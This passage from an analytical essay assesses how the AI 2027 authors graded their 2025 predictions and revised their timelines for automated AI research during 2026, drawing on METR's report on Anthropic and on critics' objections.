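The authors also made their medians available to anyone who looked. Yet Lunt, who had read the research supplements, thought Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 at publication, and reporters made similar mistakes even after the foreword explained the point. Lunt did not say the authors had misrepresented anything, and the record gives no sign that they had. The mistakes do support the objection that a year in a title conveys a confidence that a note cannot fully correct.

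Lifland conceded on the forum that he could reasonably have pushed for a date between his forecast and Kokotajlo's, though he had not really considered it at the time. He also gave some weight to the argument that people need to hear about a serious danger that might come soon, even if it probably won't. That is a good reason to publish a scenario set in 2027, but only if readers also learn that the authors thought a later date more likely than not.

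## What moved the authors in 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts later during 2025, then earlier in April, August and November 2026. By November they thought AI would probably take over AI research in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed it down. A critic could suspect them of returning to a date they favoured. Whether that suspicion is fair depends on what evidence they gave for each change and whether they had said beforehand that such evidence would change their forecasts.

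### Grading the predictions for 2025

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario with what had happened by the end of 2025. For each of 15 numerical predictions, it calculated a pace of progress, the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A pace of 100% means on schedule, and 50% means half as fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and averaged across them, which gave results between 58% and 66% depending on the kind of average. Their headline figure was roughly 65%.

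Averaging the 15 predictions individually would have given 75% or 84%. The authors rejected that method because seven of the predictions concerned computing power, which they were more sure of than what AI can do with it. They were grading their own work, so it is somewhat reassuring that they chose the lower number.

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
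| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |

The coding score rose from 72% to 74.5%, a gain of only 2.5 points instead of the expected 13. Time horizons did much better, growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, though only 0.66 times as fast as the mistaken curve that the team had circulated.

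In AI 2027, takeoff lasts from about January to December 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, those figures become 32 and 51 months, so takeoff would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, and adjusting for this gave mid-2028 to mid-2030, so by their own estimate the story was running late. But predictions about 2025 could barely test the story's claims about 2027, when it has AI doing most of the research.

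One critic argued that the 65% average mostly reflected benchmark scores and datacentres, and hid the most important result. The scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development, which the authors call uplift, and they had scored only 17% on that measure.

Lifland replied that nobody can observe uplift directly, so the score rested on an educated guess. The score also measured the pace of growth in uplift rather than its level. Since publication the team had decided that uplift in April 2025 was lower than they had believed, and measuring from the old starting point made later growth look tiny. Kokotajlo said that the line had roughly the slope they expected but was lower throughout. The critic had also put AI companies' revenue at 80% of the prediction. Lifland answered that this figure averaged revenue with valuation, and that revenue alone was ahead of the scenario.

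The reply on revenue is correct, but a company can sell a great deal of AI that does no AI research. Lower uplift matters even if it is growing at the predicted rate, because the takeoff in the scenario starts from a high level of uplift. The authors had already accepted this. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than their earlier models had, in significant part because they now expected less uplift before that point.

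With more data, the authors raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75% in July, and in August they put it at 70–90%, depending on the measures and the method. By then they had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, so some of the increase may come from that change. They calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75% and in early 2028 at 60%. They also conceded some misses that the percentages don't include. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, though it does in the story, and they doubted that the leading American companies had reached the level of security the story gives OpenBrain.

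### The forecasts of April and August

| Median for the Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) attributes the April change mostly to time horizons. METR's revised set of tasks showed a faster trend, and new models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, had continued the fast growth seen since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

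Kokotajlo also made a more subjective change. Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At a doubling time of four months, that moves his forecast about six months earlier, which is perhaps a third of his total shift. AI Futures Project also cited sales of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which had passed $2.5 billion a year within nine months of its release. It gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who still predicted automated AI research soon.

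By the summer, the time horizon was becoming less useful. METR's tasks were nearly too easy for the best models, and forecasts based on the time horizon still relied on guesses about the shape of the curve and the horizon required. Lifland told AXRP that he now put the probability of superexponential growth at 90%, up from 45% in the original model, so the shape mattered more than before.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* therefore added two other methods, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1, the part AI adds, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the added part doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The added part must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2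 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

The starting figure was very uncertain. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought its sample of programmers made the result too low. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. The same calculation gives May 2029 for an uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 for an uplift of 4.

Kokotajlo's final median was earlier than May 2028 because uplift grows faster in the full model as AI approaches full automation. He was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same answer. But he had supplied the inputs to all three, and the authors admitted they might have chosen inputs that confirmed what they already believed.

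Lifland chose a later date than the model's for his forecast, partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes, and he was glad to have taken that precaution in 2025. In the August post, the authors also clarified that their forecasts would from then on assume AI advanced as fast as was technically feasible.

### METR's report on Anthropic

The largest change came less than three months later, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that a speedup nearer 1.3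 or 3 times would not be surprising.

The measurement behind this uses an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since then, 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. With every developer's models included, the ratio was 1.4.

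METR then guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, which is roughly 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9. With the same 80%, an overall acceleration of 1.3 would give only about 1.2 for AI alone, and an overall acceleration of 3 would give 2.6.

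Outsiders can check the 1.9 against a published curve, but they can't check the 80%. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, and METR acknowledged that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Accepting the 1.7 therefore depends partly on trusting METR's judgement.

To compare the figure with the scenario, the authors used their model to reproduce the story's approximate course. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese press account from 凤凰网, that course reaches 1.7 around April 2027, while the actual value reached it in early November 2026, five months sooner. The story's own multipliers can't be compared directly because they cover only algorithms, and a better algorithm improves a model only once a company has trained with it.

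The five-month lead depends on how one makes that conversion. If one treats algorithms as half of progress and ignores the training delay, the story passes 1.7 in about autumn 2026, and reality is on schedule rather than ahead. Even being on schedule would be much faster than the 65% pace from February.

### The November forecast

Lifland, Halstead and Kokotajlo signed the new forecast on 10 November with three others, including Larsen and Dean. All six thought a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Before this forecast, even Kokotajlo, who expected an SAR soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's change was larger, since in August his median for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, had been January 2030.

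Alexander did not sign. In 2026 he separately put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 25%, defining it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

The signatories estimated the date of an SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Recent trend in AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
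| Trend in how much uplift each gain in capability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |

These five methods share a good deal of evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement counts for less than five independent results would. The first method also has a weakness. In August, the model with Kokotajlo's inputs gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November, and the other forecasters' inputs made this even less likely. The method keeps only the runs that match, so it discards more than 96% of them. That is sensible if something unlikely happened, but not if the model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues discuss several ways it might have been wrong but reach no firm conclusion.

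A result that the model gave less than a 4% chance is awkward for people who say they were very uncertain all along. They were uncertain about dates. Lifland's August forecast for the Automated Coder had an 80% interval from June 2027 to October 2070. But the model's forecast of how much AI would be speeding up research only three months later was much narrower and, if METR is right, too narrow. Lifland's allowance for unknown errors was also in the wrong direction, since he had guarded against a forecast that was too early. This supports titotal's complaint that the authors' intervals were too narrow, although most sceptics expected the error to be in the opposite direction.

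The surprise is partly excusable because the 4% was the model's figure, not Kokotajlo's final judgement, and because anyone who forecasts many quantities will sometimes be surprised by one of them. If the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range, the result is much less surprising, but there is also much less reason for the new forecast.

### The replies to the November forecast

Others drew similar conclusions from METR's report. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but not with all of it. Mowshowitz put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the expected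 outcome, but also thought the report should have surprised people less, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this kind of acceleration for months.

Tadepalli (2026) went further in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, after writing an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings. Tadepalli's first objection was that evidence about automating AI research doesn't bear on the next step, from an SAR to TED-AI. People with long timelines often think that step will be slow because it needs data from fields outside AI research. The objection is right about the METR report, and it applies much more to the 35–65% for TED-AI than to the SAR forecast.

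Tadepalli also doubted that AI had caused most of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more of it. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt that Tadepalli used, doubling the growth rate of experimental compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast. If the effects multiply, that would explain about a third of a 1.9-fold acceleration, leaving most of it to AI or something else.

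The third objection concerns how much faster AI makes researchers. Anthropic's staff had reported speedups of up to 12 times in informal polls, and Tadepalli had earlier calculated that a speedup of 7 could account for nearly all of the AI-driven acceleration. But by the same model, a speedup of 7 implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. Tadepalli found this absurd and pointed to a survey at OpenAI, where the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, which implies a speedup of only about 1.3. The survey leaves out part of what AI contributes, because GPT-5.2 was itself a useful assistant, but that is unlikely to explain the gap between 1.3 and 7.

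If Tadepalli is right about the cause, the authors' estimate of 1.7 is too high and the February 2027 date loses its support. But Lifland and colleagues found that extending the recent measured rate of progress, with no further acceleration, still gives an SAR by the end of 2027. A sceptic would have to argue that the recent rate won't last, for instance because Anthropic can't keep increasing its experimental compute so quickly.

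### What the authors said would change their minds

The authors changed their forecasts partly because of evidence they had named in advance. In spring 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that if the growth of time horizons was speeding up, this would be clear by the summer and his timelines would shorten. That summer he moved his forecast to a later date, and in April 2026 he moved it to an earlier one, when new data confirmed the faster trend. In a discussion with someone who expected no superhuman AI engineers before 2030, he had suggested checking whether time horizons would level off or grow at least fourfold in a year. By Lifland and Filan's rough figures on AXRP, time horizons rose from about 2 hours to 14 in a year. Kokotajlo's test was not hard to pass, because a doubling every six months is enough.

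In the grading exercise, Lifland and Kokotajlo also said they would compare events with the scenario and move their expectations earlier or later to match. They named figures to watch in 2026, including the leading company's revenue and valuation, which the scenario puts at $55 billion and $2.5 trillion. They don't seem to have set in advance how far any given result would move a forecast. They expected that even by the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

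Lifland told AXRP that if he is right that growth in time horizons will become superexponential, AI's success rate should eventually fall less steeply as tasks get longer. He conceded that this was perhaps not happening yet, but said that his belief in eventual superexponential growth is not very sensitive to past data. A slow year might therefore change when he expects the speed-up without changing his belief that it will come.

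The authors have mostly offered reasons that would lengthen their timelines rather than specific thresholds. AI Futures Project said in April that if nobody at the AI companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a pretty good reason to doubt one would arrive by then. Lifland has mentioned shortages of training data and the slower growth in computing power and hiring that his models already assume for later years.

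The November change fits this record less well. The authors had long treated uplift as important, and anyone could use the odds from their August model to measure the surprise. But no author seems to have said beforehand what level of AI-driven acceleration would make an SAR in 2027 likely, or that a report from inside one company would be enough to show that level.

None of the authors seems to have said what they would conclude if 2027 ends without an Automated Coder or an SAR. Their grading method implies that they should lower their estimate of the pace of progress and move their dates later. But if a pause or new regulation had slowed AI, the forecast's condition would not be met, and the forecast would not be tested. The condition is reasonable, especially since the authors are calling for such a pause, but people could disagree about how much of a slowdown is enough to count.

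A miss would also count more heavily against the new forecast than against the scenario. Suppose a forecaster gives an SAR a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a sceptic gives it 1%. If none arrives and nobody has slowed AI down, the odds calculation used earlier multiplies the odds on the forecaster by 0.40/0.99, or about 0.40. A reader who began with even odds would end up about 29% confident in the forecaster. If the forecaster had said 20%, the reader would end up about 45% confident. The forecaster who said 60% could not defend the miss by saying that 2027 was the mode and not the median, because they thought an SAR more likely than not to arrive by then.
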